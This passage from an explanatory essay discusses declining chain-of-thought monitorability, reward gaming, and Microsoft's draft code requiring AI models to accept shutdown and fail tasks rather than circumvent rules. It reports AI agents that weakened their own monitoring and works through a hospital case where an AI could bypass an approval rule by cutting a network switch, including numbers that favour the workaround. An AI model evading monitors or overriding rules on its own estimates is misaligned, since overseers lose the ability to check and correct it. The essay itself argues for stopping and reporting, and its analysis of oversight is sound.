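The trend may be hard to reverse. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Wang and colleagues at OpenAI, 2026) found that the ability to reason without writing closely tracks improvements in pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict huge amounts of text. If better pretraining causes the change, developers can't prevent it just by avoiding a particular mistake later in training. They would have to give up some general ability or find another way to see what a model is doing. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder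 to monitor* (2026) concludes that other methods can't yet fully replace visible reasoning.

This weakens one of the assumptions behind the advice in *MONA*. In January 2025, Farquhar and colleagues didn't recommend their method for systems of the time, because developers could probably still detect and correct gaming. They expected monitoring to become insufficient as systems improved.

People often can't explain their actions either, but their actions are at least familiar. When a system acts in an unfamiliar way and doesn't write down why, its overseer has neither experience nor an explanation to judge the action by. Unless the overseer can check or reverse the action in time, it may be better to keep the system closer to human behaviour, even if it then repeats some human mistakes.

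### Failing a task instead of working around a rule

Designers can also set limits that a system must respect regardless of its own assessment of them. In September 2026 Microsoft published a draft of Microsoft AI's *Humanist AI Code of Conduct*, a set of principles for the company's own models. *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* (Revell, 2026) reports that the 37-page document is meant to guide development from 2027. THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026) reports that the draft ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task. Under the draft, a model must accept being shut down and must fail a task rather than work around the rules.

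In most office work, this rule does little harm. If a coding agent can't finish a task without switching off a safety monitor, it stops and reports the problem, and an engineer loses an hour. OpenAI's agents that weakened their own monitoring would have broken this rule, and nothing terrible would have happened if they had left the work undone.

The rule is harder to defend when inaction is dangerous. Suppose a hospital lets an AI disconnect office computers by itself, but requires a person's approval before it disconnects anything on a ward. One night the AI detects an attack spreading from a ward computer, and the person on call doesn't answer. No rule mentions the network switch the computer is plugged into, so the AI could turn that off instead. Under Microsoft's draft, it would have to leave the computer connected and keep calling for help.

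Suppose a real attack would do 100 points of harm if the AI waits, and a needless disconnection would do 20 by briefly cutting doctors off from patient records. The workaround is then better on average if the AI is right about the attack more than 17 percent of the time. But if the switch also carries signals from patients' heart monitors, a needless disconnection might do 900 points of harm, and the AI would have to be right more than 90 percent of the time. The AI would rely on its own estimates of all these numbers when nobody could check them. If it misjudged what the switch is connected to, it would be just as confident that its workaround was justified.

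The hospital can avoid most of this problem by deciding in advance what should happen when nobody answers. It might allow the AI to disconnect one ward computer after two minutes without a reply, provided that it alerts the staff and a nurse can reconnect the computer with a button. The AI would then be acting within the rules. Few human technicians would respond to an attack in two minutes at that hour, but the staff could foresee the AI's action and reverse it.

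Designers also need to define "failing a task" for systems that can't simply stop. A car that ends its journey early still has to drive to a safe place to stop, so its designers need to work out beforehand which actions remain available after a failure.

Some emergencies will not fit any written exception, and in some of those a model that obeys the rule will let people come to harm that it could have prevented. This is a serious drawback, but probably worth accepting while people can do so little to verify a model's judgement in the moment. Designers can reduce the harm over time by having the model stop and report which rule blocked it. A hospital can then review what the rule prevented and add the missing exceptions. If the model quietly works around the rule and all goes well, the staff may never learn that the rule needed changing, or that the model would break it.
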